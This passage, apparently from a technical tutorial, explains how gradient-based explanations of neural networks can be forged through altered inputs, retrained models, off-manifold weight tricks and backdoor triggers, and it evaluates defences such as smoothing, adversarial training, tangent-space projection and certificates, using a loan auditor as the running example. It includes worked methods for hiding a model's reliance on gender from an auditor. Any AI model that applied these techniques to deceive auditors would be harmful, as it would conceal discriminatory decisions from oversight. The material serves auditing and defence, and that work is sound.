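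Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular turns. A circle of radius 0.02 has a curvature of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, so a step of 0.02 along it turns the perpendicular by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. Surfaces in many dimensions curve by different amounts in different directions, and Dombrowski and colleagues bound the change in the explanation by the largest of these curvatures:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

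Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are two nearby inputs with the same score, λ_max is the largest curvature in that neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface of equal score. C depends on the network's weights, and β on how abruptly its units switch on. Each short step along the path turns n by at most λ_max times the length of the step, and the proof adds up these turns over the whole path. It also requires the unscaled gradient to stay above some minimum size, because the direction of a very short gradient can change easily.

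The networks in these experiments use ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted total is negative and the total itself when it is positive. This puts a sharp corner at zero, where the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection. The softplus function rounds the corner off:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

With a large β it is almost a ReLU, and with a small β it bends gently.

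Take one unit whose weights have a norm (overall length) of 10, and shift its input by 0.02 in the direction of the weights. The unit's total rises by 0.2, say from −0.1 to 0.1. A ReLU unit switches on along the way, and its gradient jumps from 0 to 10. For the softplus unit we can use a simpler bound from the same group. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the unscaled gradient changes by at most the distance moved times the largest size of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For one softplus unit the Hessian's size is at most β/4 times the squared norm of the weights, so with β = 1 the gradient can change by at most

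(β/4) × 100 × 0.02 = 0.5

The actual change is 0.4996, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

A single unit's gradient changes only in length, so each feature's share of it stays the same. The shares change when one unit switches off and another switches on. Suppose a score is the sum of two units, one for debt and one for postcode, each with a weight of 10 and each switching on at zero. An applicant has a debt value of −0.01 and a postcode value of 0.01, so only the postcode unit is on and the score is 0.1. Swapping the two values leaves the score at 0.1, but now only the debt unit is on, so the gradient depends entirely on debt instead of postcode.

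| Type of unit | Shares of debt and postcode before | Shares after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% and 100% | 100% and 0% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 27% and 73% | 73% and 27% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 47.5% and 52.5% | 52.5% and 47.5% |

The two records are 0.028 apart in a straight line and 0.034 apart along the ReLU network's surface of equal score, because the path along the surface goes round two corners. In a large network with a heavily folded surface, the gap between these two distances can be far greater, which is how two pictures that look the same can have completely different explanation maps.

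The last row of the table also shows a drawback of smoothing. The shares hardly change, but they were wrong to begin with. In the ReLU model, a small change in this applicant's postcode value would alter the score but a small change in debt would not, yet the smoothed explanation gives the two features almost equal shares.

### Smoothing the explanation

Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about whether to repair explanation methods or models. Our auditor cannot retrain the lender's model, so she can only repair the explanation method.

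The repair that takes the least computation is β-smoothing, proposed by Dombrowski and colleagues. The auditor copies the network, replaces every ReLU in the copy with a softplus (with parameter β), and computes the explanation from the copy. The original network still makes the decisions. A β of about 1 worked well in their tests. Lowering β on manipulated photographs restored the original maps for all six explanation methods, although the theory covers only gradients. Like an ordinary gradient map, the method needs one forward pass and one backward pass (which computes the gradient) through the network.

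SmoothGrad, an older method that its inventors designed to make maps less noisy, averages the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise εᵢ added:

h(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ∇g(x − εᵢ)

N is usually between 10 and 50, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to it. For a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over infinitely many copies, with noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution, gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. To match β = 1 in the unit above, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.18, nine times the adversary's shift of 0.02. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but averaging and softplus produced similar-looking maps in those networks and resisted manipulation about equally well.

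An adversary who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with 100 targeted manipulations, and the forged maps resembled their targets less than before, even though the pictures were changed as much or more. They reported similarity scores but did not count how many forgeries would still have fooled a reader, so the remaining risk is hard to judge. Smoothing has done worse against altered models. Noppel (2026) reports in a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, that an adversary who planned for SmoothGrad when building a backdoor regained the attack's full effect.

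A smoothed map also describes a different network from the one that makes the decisions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that as β fell, gradient maps became more like those of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network by fixed rules. An auditor who uses β-smoothing should at least run the smoothed copy on real applications and check how often it agrees with the original. If the copy would have refused different people, its gradients are poor evidence of how the lender makes decisions.

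### Training a flatter model

A lender worried about applicants with doctored forms can change the model itself. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of making the Hessian smaller. They trained the network with softplus units from the start, applied weight decay (which penalises large weights), and added a penalty on the Hessian to the training loss.

Weight decay is a standard part of training and adds almost no computation. In the single softplus unit, the bound depends on the square of the weights' norm, so halving the weights cuts the bound on the gradient's change to a quarter. For networks with several layers, the bound multiplies the norms of all the layers. Designers can still use it to see which quantities to reduce, but it soon becomes too large to be a useful guarantee. With ten layers of norm 3, the product of the norms alone is 59,049, while two gradients scaled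 to length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

The penalty on the Hessian changes the training loss to

L = L₀ + ζ × Σ ‖H(x)‖²

where L₀ is the usual loss, the sum runs over the training examples, ‖H‖² is the sum of all the squared second derivatives, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass for every input value, or 3,072 passes for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which used the exact penalty as a point of comparison, calls it very time-consuming. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it instead. They draw a random vector v, compute v · ∇g, and differentiate the result once more. The squared length of what comes out equals ‖H‖² on average, and each draw costs two backward passes.

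Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed penalising only the largest curvature. If a surface curves by 3 in one direction and 4 in another, their penalty acts on the 4, while the Hessian penalty acts on roughly the combined value, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Their penalty acts directly on the quantity in the 2019 bound, but training may flatten one direction and leave another almost as curved.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested their three methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with networks that reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. Each method made the maps more stable, and all three together worked best. But the team disturbed the pictures only with random noise, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pixel range. Noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate change, so these results don't establish how stable the maps would be against an adversary.

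*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* proposes a training method that widens the gaps between features' importance and ignores curvature. The wider the gap, the larger the disturbance needed to change the features' order. For example, an adversary needs a larger disturbance to swap postcode and debt if their shares are 50 and 20 per cent than if they are 36 and 34 per cent. This suits a reader who only looks at which features come first.

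Other training methods compare the model's behaviour at an input with its behaviour nearby. Robust attribution training, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the explanation of the change itself. In Noppel's notation its loss is

L = CE(x̃) + λ × ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁

where x̃ is the altered input, CE is the usual classification loss, and IG(x, x̃) is the integrated-gradients explanation of how the loss changes on the way from x to x̃. The last term adds up the sizes of the shares and disregards their signs. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the loss has not changed, but the penalty is 10. The training therefore discourages trade-offs that cancel out in the answer and still show up in the explanation.

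The cosine criterion of Joo and colleagues (2023) compares the gradient at x with the gradient at a randomly shifted input x + δ. Apart from its weighting of the classification loss, it adds the penalty

λ₁ × (1 − cos(∇f(x), ∇f(x + δ))) + λ₂ × ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖²

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, even if their lengths differ. A heat map usually shows relative importance, so gradients of (2, 4) and (3, 6) give the same shares. A Hessian penalty would penalize this harmless difference in length, and the second term here does too. Because the shifts are random, training does not expose the model to the worst shift an adversary could find.

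Tang and colleagues (2022) call their method adversarial training for explanations, although it does not use an adversary's inputs. It shifts each image at right angles to the gradient of the model's score and trains the model to give nearly the same score as before the shift. These directions run along the surface of equal score, so the training flattens that surface in exactly the directions an adversary would move.

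### Testing these defences against strong attacks

For years researchers tested training methods of this kind only narrowly. According to Noppel, the earlier papers on training with adversarial examples for explanations all used integrated gradients and measured the stability of their maps against a single attack, by Ghorbani and colleagues. They also measured the robustness of the answers on one set of altered pictures and that of the explanations on another. Noppel's thesis, published in 2026, compares nine methods under several kinds of attack.

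The comparison includes ordinary adversarial training, which researchers developed to protect answers. The developer attacks the model during training, gives the altered pictures their correct labels, and trains on them:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the alteration and y for the correct label. The thesis tests three versions. PGD-AT is the basic one, TRADES balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against resistance to altered ones, and MART gives extra weight to pictures that the model finds hard. Noppel also extends each version with penalties that keep the explanations close to those of the original model, and marks these extensions with an X.

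The tests used CIFAR-10 and GradCAM, a method that combines gradients with the activity of a late layer to make a coarse heat map. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels and tried to make the map show a square while the model's answer stayed correct. Noppel tuned the attack separately for each defended model and ran it for 500 steps, which made this a fair test of an adaptive adversary. Attacks on answers reached full strength quickly, but attacks on explanations needed at least 200 steps, so a short test would have made the defences look stronger than they were. Seven people had judged a sample of maps to set how closely a map had to match the square to count as forged.

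| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Maps forged | Change in honest maps | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 |
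| Robust attribution (Chen) | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 |
| Cosine criterion (Joo) | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 |
| Training for explanations (Tang) | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped almost every forgery, although it had never used an explanation. Noppel does not establish why. Curvature is a plausible reason, because Dombrowski and colleagues mention that others had already proposed a similar curvature penalty to protect answers. The training also reduced accuracy, causing 12 to 17 more mistakes in every 100 pictures. A model that loses 12 percentage points of accuracy must decide at least 12 per cent of cases differently from the original, so a lender that wants to keep its old decisions could not accept it.

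Noppel concludes that the extra work of protecting explanations during training brings little or no benefit at present. That is fair across all the attacks in the thesis, but X-TRADES did better than the ordinary methods against an adversary who wants to change the explanation map while keeping the model's answer. It blocked these forgeries and lost only 4 points of accuracy, though each pass took about six times the computing time. However, when the adversary also tried to change the answer, X-TRADES kept the right answer for only about 3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 35 per cent for PGD-AT.

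Much of the failure of robust attribution training comes from the kind of altered picture used in the training. The figures in the table come from models trained on pictures altered to change the map and keep the answer. When Noppel used the same method with pictures altered to change the answer, almost no forgeries succeeded, though accuracy fell to about 70 per cent. The first kind of picture probably works badly because an adversary who wants to preserve the answer pushes the picture towards its correct class, which gives the model very easy examples to learn from.

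The comparison also puts some methods at a greater disadvantage than others. Chen and colleagues designed their training for integrated gradients, and Noppel had to adapt it to GradCAM. Joo and colleagues had not tested their method on GradCAM. Noppel ran Tang and colleagues' method with settings they had published for a different network. These methods might score higher with better tuning, and the ranking would need to be tested on loan records before being applied to them.

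The column for honest maps shows a drawback of retraining that earlier studies largely overlooked. It gives the average squared difference between the original and retrained models' maps of the same unaltered picture. This difference matters because a model that produced the same map for every picture would be impossible to manipulate but would explain nothing. Retraining with the cosine criterion changed honest maps by 0.108, about two-thirds of the 0.163 by which the attack changed the undefended model's maps. A user of the retrained model would be safer from forged explanations but would see rather different explanations from those the original model gave.

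Models trained against a false explanation map that highlighted the left half of the image also resisted forgeries that highlighted the right half, so the developer need not guess which false map an adversary wants. Steadier explanations did not help the attacker here, contrary to Noppel and Wressnegger's worry. Under an attack that changed the answer but kept the explanation, the undefended model got no answers right, while models trained with the three ordinary forms of adversarial training got between 31 and 38 per cent right.

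### Averaging several explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen proposed a defence that needs no retraining, which is to average the maps of several methods:

h(x) = (1/K) × Σₖ hₖ(x)

If an auditor averages the maps from K explanation methods and an adversary forges one without changing the others, the average moves only 1/K as far as the forged map. In an example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, the adversary forged the map of guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The average of three alternative methods was less affected. However, the auditor has to run every method, and the average is harder to interpret than its parts. If one method gives postcode 60 per cent because the score is sensitive to it, and another gives it zero under a different definition of importance, the average of 30 per cent measures neither quantity.

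Averaging explanations as a defence depends on manipulations not carrying over from one method to another. Noppel tested this on models with a backdoor by measuring the distance between each explanation map and the one the adversary wanted. For a model built to fool plain gradients, the distance was 0.12 under plain gradients, 1.52 under GradCAM and 1.61 under Relevance-CAM. Manipulations partly carried over between GradCAM and Relevance-CAM, which are closely related, with distances of 0.35 and 0.58. An auditor who averages explanations should therefore choose methods that work in different ways.

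Noppel also built a model to fool all three methods at once, and the distances dropped to between 0.03 and 0.05, smaller than those of the models built to fool one method. Preserving the model's accuracy was harder. In one version of this attack, the model was right about 91 per cent of ordinary pictures but only 68 per cent of those carrying the backdoor's trigger. In another version, the figures were 87 and 81 per cent. Noppel argues that an adversary cannot know which methods an auditor will use and probably cannot prepare for every one. As with LIME and SHAP, this favours an auditor who keeps her choice private, but it helps less if auditors all use the same few popular tools.

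These figures come from altered models, and altered inputs may behave differently. Dombrowski and colleagues forged the maps of six methods in separate runs. They did not measure whether an image altered to mislead one method also misled the other five. They did find that smoothing makes gradient maps look more like those of other methods, and Noppel's manipulations carried over best between similar methods. Together, these findings suggest that smoothing and averaging may overlap.

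The evidence on transfer between models is more reassuring. Noppel altered images to forge one network's explanation map, then tested them on two other networks trained separately for the same task. The maps from those two networks were no closer to the adversary's target than they were without an attack on the explanation. If loan models behave like these image networks, an applicant without the lender's weights would gain little by developing an attack on a model they trained themselves.

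An applicant also usually controls only some of the fields. Noppel tested the equivalent for pictures by leaving one quarter of each untouched. The forged explanation was least accurate in that quarter, where the average squared error for plain gradients was 0.199, compared with 0.132 to 0.135 in the other three. If the same holds for forms, an applicant who can misstate their debt but not their postcode will find it harder to falsify the postcode's share of the explanation.

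The lender has neither problem, because it owns the weights and does not need to alter any application. It can manipulate explanations even when the surface of equal score is flat, because it can change the model itself. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's maker can freely choose the model's gradients in directions that lead off the data while keeping its answers on real data the same.

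## Gradient explanations and altered models

A model with two features shows how the lender can choose its gradients without changing a decision. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real record, and compare these models:

f = x₁

f′ = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so both models give everyone the same score. The gradient is (1, 0) for f and (11, −10) for f′. An auditor who turns the gradients into shares gets 100 and 0 per cent for f, but 52 and 48 per cent for f′.

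A gradient measures the effect of changing one feature alone, but no two real applicants differ in only one feature. The lender can therefore replace the 10 with any other number, and the change won't show up in any file of past decisions. Reducing the model's curvature doesn't prevent this either, because f′ has none.

### How much freedom the lender has

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues prove how closely the lender can match an explanation of its choice. Suppose a record has D features, but real records vary in only d independent directions around any given point, which leaves the gradient free in the other D − d. For any target explanation t, there is a model f̃ that gives the original answers on all real data and whose gradient satisfies

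(1/D) × Σⱼ (∂f̃/∂xⱼ − tⱼ)² ≤ d/D

once all the values are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 30 real directions, the average squared error is at most 30/784, or about 0.04. For a form with four fields and three real directions the limit is 0.75, which guarantees the lender very little.

One direction in which the data do not vary can be enough to manipulate a gradient explanation. Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model scores applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third field, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is then zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model without changing anyone's score. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender's share of the gradient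 falls from 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

The bank has made the other two weights enormous and left the weight on gender unchanged. An auditor who saw the signed weights might wonder why two fields that always move together have such large weights with opposite signs. A chart showing only the sizes of the weights would hide the opposite signs, and a neural network with thousands of inputs has no short list of weights to inspect.

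The trick also depends on how closely the data follow the rule. With a multiplier of 1,000, an error of 0.001 in an applicant's tax figure (on a scale where the highest income is 1) shifts the manipulated score by 1, more than half the 1.8 points that separate a man from a woman with the same income. Rounding errors of that size would change real decisions. But the bank could use a multiplier of 10 instead, which reduces the shift to 0.01 and still lowers gender's share to 6 per cent.

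### Retrained image networks

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three well-known image networks so that their explanations changed while their accuracy stayed close to the original. In one test, they trained the networks to make the GradCAM map highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture contained. They checked accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set and the maps on 10,000 of its pictures.

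| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps moved to the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Heo and colleagues chose the cut-off for a successful change themselves, so the last column depends partly on their judgement. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all their manipulated networks. A lender that can tolerate changes in only 1 per cent of its decisions could not accept the larger falls.

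Producing a specific false explanation was harder. The team tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in 200 composite pictures that contained both. When the explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, the swap worked about 95 per cent of the time on VGG19 and about a third of the time on ResNet50, but never on DenseNet121. The team also manipulated a network that predicts income from personal data. Race and sex were prominent in its original explanation but disappeared from the new one, and the network lost essentially no accuracy.

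Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed which pixels the networks relied on, which would make the new maps accurate. Using DenseNet121, they disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the prediction worsened. When they followed the original map, predictions worsened almost equally in the original and manipulated networks, so both still relied on much the same pixels. Following the manipulated map did less damage than disturbing pixels at random.

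An auditor could use this check, since it requires only the model and its current explanation. If disturbing the features the explanation ranks as important changes the model's output less than disturbing random ones, the explanation is faulty. However, the disturbed inputs are artificial, so a lender that expects the test can train its model to respond differently to them, as it can with LIME's probes.

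Other simple checks did less well. Adding random noise to the weights affected the accuracy of an original and a manipulated ResNet50 in much the same way and did not undo the manipulation. Adversarial training stopped almost every forged picture in Noppel's comparison, but it did not stop the network's maker from moving the maps to the frame. SmoothGrad held up better. When Heo and colleagues manipulated VGG19's plain gradients, the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false only after top-five accuracy (how often the correct label was among the network's top five) had fallen by about 10 points. This was a fairly mild test, because they had not aimed the manipulation at SmoothGrad itself.

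Using a second explanation method would often have exposed these networks. The networks retrained to move GradCAM's map to the frame also moved relevance propagation's map there for at most 6 per cent of pictures. But Anders and colleagues later used a single network to manipulate the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input. The maps showed the number 42, whatever the picture. Across their experiments, similarity to the target map was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. They reported that accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, although their figures for CIFAR-10 show losses of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

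### Projecting the gradient back onto the data

If the lender controls the gradient only in directions in which real data never vary, the auditor can remove the gradient's components in those directions. Anders and colleagues call this a tangent-space projection, because the directions in which real data vary at a point form the data manifold's tangent space at that point. The method has four steps.

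1. The auditor finds the record's nearest neighbours in a set of real data.
2. She fits a flat sheet of d dimensions as closely as possible to the record and its neighbours. The sheet is her estimate of the tangent space.
3. She computes the model's ordinary gradient at the record.
4. She keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the sheet and discards the rest.

If q₁ to q_d are directions of length 1 that span the sheet at right angles to one another, the projected explanation is

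ĥ = Σᵢ (qᵢ · ∇f) × qᵢ

In the two-feature example, the only real direction is (1, 1). Projecting (1, 0) onto it gives (0.5, 0.5). Projecting (11, −10) gives ((11 − 10)/2, (11 − 10)/2), which is also (0.5, 0.5), so the projection removes the manipulation.

The projection also removes information about which feature the model uses. A third model that uses only x₂ has the gradient (0, 1), and its projection is (0.5, 0.5) too. Suppose x₁ records an applicant's ethnic group and x₂ their district, in a city where each group lives in its own district. The projected explanation is the same whether the model uses ethnicity, district or a mixture. Past decisions cannot show which it uses either, because the models would differ only over someone who lived in another group's district. The auditor could invent such a person and query the model, but the lender can choose the model's answers for people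 who don't exist, so she needs real applicants who live outside their group's district.

Projection works much better in the bank example, where gender varies independently of the other fields. The first three rows of the table follow from the bank's weights and the exact tax rule. The last row shows the result when the auditor's estimate of the tax rate is slightly wrong.

| Explanation | Gender | Income | Tax |
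|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary gradient | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Manipulated model, ordinary gradient | 0.1% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Either model, projected with a tax rate of 40% | 88.2% | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| Manipulated model, projected with a tax rate of 39% | 6.9% | 67.0% | 26.1% |

With the right tax rate, gender returns to first place, and tax receives a small share that would be wrong for the original model. If the rate is off by one percentage point, the manipulation largely survives, because the weights in the free direction are so large that a substantial part of them remains in the explanation even when the sheet is only slightly tilted. An accurate tax rate therefore matters most when the lender has manipulated the model most heavily.

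The result also depends on how many dimensions the auditor chooses for the sheet. Too many would include directions that the lender controls, while too few would delete directions in which real people differ, and perhaps the feature she is looking for. Anders and colleagues chose 30 dimensions for pictures of handwritten digits and clothing by checking how well the sheet could reproduce the pictures.

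Fitting a sheet to nearest neighbours worked for these two picture sets. It failed for CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours showed different scenes, not slight variations of the same one. Anders and colleagues instead used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it from the code. They estimated the real directions from how the rebuilt picture changes when the code changes slightly. Training and applying the autoencoders took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The proof that this method recovers the tangent space assumes a perfectly trained autoencoder, and the team expected larger photographs, such as those in ImageNet, to require heavy computation and be difficult to handle.

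On both the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, projection removed most of the visible 42, and the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike again. Anders and colleagues also retrained a network on the clothing pictures to falsify the projected maps directly. These maps resembled the 42 far less than the ordinary maps had, even when the team put more than twice as much weight on the manipulation. In theory, if the sheet were known exactly, an adversary could not change the projected gradient without changing the network's answers on real data. In practice, the adversary can still exploit errors in the estimate of the sheet, and the team did not measure how much the protection weakens as those errors grow.

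Yes/no fields in loan records cause a further problem that pictures do not have. In the bank example, two people of different gender are at least 2 units apart, while two people of the same gender are never more than about 1.1 apart. A woman's nearest neighbours are therefore all women, provided the data include enough of them. Because gender does not vary among these neighbours, the fitting software may discard it altogether, even though it varies among real applicants. Anders and colleagues avoided this problem because their exact tax rule meant they did not have to estimate the sheet from neighbours. An auditor with yes/no fields would have to compare people across those fields explicitly.

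Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the projection can resist a manipulated model because it depends only on the data set. But the auditor must be able to trust the data. If the lender supplies only records from one district, postcode doesn't vary in the sample, and the projection removes postcode from every explanation.

Projection can also be useful when nobody has manipulated the model. Training on real data still leaves the gradient undetermined in the same free directions, so part of an ordinary map is mostly due to chance. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) estimated the manifolds of five image data sets, including chest X-rays and retinal scans, and found that maps closer to the tangent space looked more meaningful to people. This favors projected maps, though a map that looks meaningful can still be wrong.

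### Explanations that change only when a trigger is present

The manipulated models described so far give false explanations to everyone who examines them, but a model with a backdoor can give ordinary explanations until its trigger appears in the input. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates triggers that change the explanation, the answer or both. In one case, an Android app classifier labelled malicious apps as harmless when they carried the trigger, and the explanation highlighted harmless features.

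Our lender might put a trigger in the files it prepares for the auditor. A colleague who tested the model on other records would find nothing unusual. The auditor's simplest precaution is to enter some applications herself from the original documents and compare the explanations with those for the lender's files. This fails if genuine applications already contain the trigger.

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, proposed a defence that needs no retraining. It changes batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network using averages stored during training and two learned numbers for each channel. They found that the learned numbers helped carry the backdoor. Their defence discards these numbers and the stored averages, and rescales the signals using only the inputs currently being processed.

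They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on traffic-sign pictures. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for triggers designed to change the explanation but not the answer. The error is the average squared difference from the unmanipulated network's map, and accuracy is measured on pictures with the trigger.

| Explanation method | Error before defence | Error after defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
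|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.03 | 82% | 73% |
| GradCAM | 0.33 | 0.05 | 89% | 85% |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.28 | 0.02 | 89% | 86% |

Kadir and colleagues report that their defence reduced explanation error by 91 per cent and successful changes to the answer by 99 per cent. It worked less well for plain gradients. When the adversary had trained the backdoor with a different measure of similarity, the defence reduced error on that measure from 0.55 to 0.17 for Relevance-CAM, but only from 0.50 to 0.41 for plain gradients. On traffic signs, a trigger meant to change the answer and preserve the gradient map still succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Networks trained with softplus units, the smoothing that helps against altered inputs, remained vulnerable to all three kinds of trigger.

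The defence also cannot protect a network without batch normalisation, because it works by replacing that component. Kadir and colleagues easily planted triggers in such networks and left protecting them to future work. They found that several ways of bypassing batch normalisation during the attack ruined the network's ordinary accuracy, which would expose the adversary. But a lender that designs its own model can leave batch normalisation out from the start.

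### Whether ordinary backdoor cleaning would help

Ordinary backdoors change a model's answers. Noppel and Wressnegger expected the methods for removing them to remove triggered explanations too, but considered it an open question whether those methods work when the answer stays the same. Kadir and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or pruning to clean a model, so their results do not answer that question. The way each method works gives some reason to doubt that it would succeed in this case.

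Fine-tuning means training the suspect model a little further on clean data. This corrects wrong answers, but a model with a falsified explanation may not give any. In the two-feature example, every clean record has the form (a, a), so each step of ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount. The weights start at (11, −10), so the difference between them stays at 21 however long the training lasts. If the auditor fine-tunes the model towards slightly higher scores, say 1.2 times x₁, the weights end at (11.1, −9.9), and the explanation is almost as false as before.

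Adding weight decay would help here. It shrinks both weights at every step, while fitting the data pushes their sum back towards 1, so the model ends close to (0.5, 0.5), the same result as projection. At a shrinkage of 0.1 per cent per step, halving the difference between the weights takes about 700 steps, so a short run would leave much of the manipulation in place. It would take an experiment to find out whether this carries over to large networks with triggers.

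Pruning removes units that contribute little on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) combines it with fine-tuning to restore the lost accuracy, and reports that this completely disabled most backdoors aimed at a chosen answer. Fine-tuning alone can miss a backdoor because, as *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) explains, the units behind an ordinary one are often inactive on clean data. A triggered explanation need not depend on such inactive units. In the networks that Kadir and colleagues examined, the manipulation slightly changed the weights of every layer, so there were no obvious units to prune.

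Many backdoor detectors look for the class that a trigger makes the model predict. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) suppresses the features that normally support each class and checks whether one class still gets an unusually strong response. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random noise into the final part of the network and compares the responses across classes. Both methods could plausibly catch a trigger that changes the predicted class, whether or not it also changes the explanation. A trigger that changes only the explanation leaves the predicted class the same, so these methods may find no unusual class.

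Checks on the weights do not need a diverted class. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one for small language models that looks for anomalies in the changes made by fine-tuning. It caught every backdoored model in its tests, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models in one run, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed those false alarms. For one family of models, the detection threshold was based on a single clean model. These backdoors changed the models' output, and a falsified explanation might be harder to detect in the weights. Kadir and colleagues found that the main weights of their manipulated networks stayed very similar to those of the originals, and an auditor usually has no original for comparison. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a model's maker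 can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find.

Cleaning is more useful to someone who downloads a model than to our auditor. The person who downloads it can use the cleaned model and explain its decisions from then on. The auditor has to explain refusals that the lender's original model has already produced, and a cleaned copy may reach the same answers in a different way.

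## Guarantees that an explanation will not change

A defence that stops every manipulation its designers try may still fail against one they did not think of, and results can vary with the test. In Noppel's comparison, ordinary adversarial training stopped almost every forged GradCAM map. But it hardly helped when Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the plain gradient maps of networks that classify handwritten digits. In the adversarially trained network, about 58.5 per cent of the most important pixels were still ranked among the most important after the attack, compared with 57.3 per cent in an ordinary network.

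A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter an explanation by more than a stated amount. The allowed changes are usually all those up to a certain size, including ones that nobody has tried. Levine and colleagues count how many of the K most important pixels are still in the top K after the picture changes. If R* is the count after the worst allowed change, then

R_cert ≤ R* ≤ R_attack

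An attack that leaves 17 of the top 20 pixels in place shows only that at most 17 remain in the worst case, while a certificate for 12 pixels proves that at least 12 do. Levine and colleagues think calculating R* itself is probably intractable for most modern models.

### Kinds of guarantee

Noppel and Wressnegger sort guarantees by how far they let an explanation move. Let h(x) be the explanation of an input x, x̃ an altered input, and d a measure of distance. The main guarantees are

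Lipschitz continuity: d(h(x), γh(x̃)) ≤ K × d(x, x̃)

Similarity: d(h(x), γh(x̃)) ≤ ε

Equality: h(x) = γh(x̃)

The positive number γ rescales one explanation before the comparison, because usually only relative importance matters. Under Lipschitz continuity, the explanation can change by at most K times the change in the input, while similarity sets one fixed limit on the explanation's change.

Each guarantee can cover all altered inputs x̃ or only those within a radius δ of x, so that d(x, x̃) ≤ δ. It can also be limited to altered inputs that the model puts in the same class as x, so that F(x) = F(x̃). This limit is reasonable for our lender, since an approval and a refusal may deserve different explanations.

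Equality implies both of the other guarantees. Lipschitz continuity within a radius δ implies similarity within that radius for any ε of at least Kδ. For example, the earlier bound on a softplus unit's gradient, without rescaling, has K = 25, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.5. Similarity does not imply Lipschitz continuity, because an explanation that stays within ε can still jump between two almost identical inputs. A guarantee without the same-class condition implies the same guarantee with it, but the reverse does not hold.

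Some of these guarantees are too strict to be useful. If equality held within a small radius of every possible input, and small steps could connect any two inputs, every input would have the same explanation. Equality is therefore useful only around particular inputs. By the same reasoning, Lipschitz continuity over short distances implies Lipschitz continuity over long ones, provided every point on the straight line between two inputs is a possible input. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this condition fails for categorical fields, which many loan forms contain.

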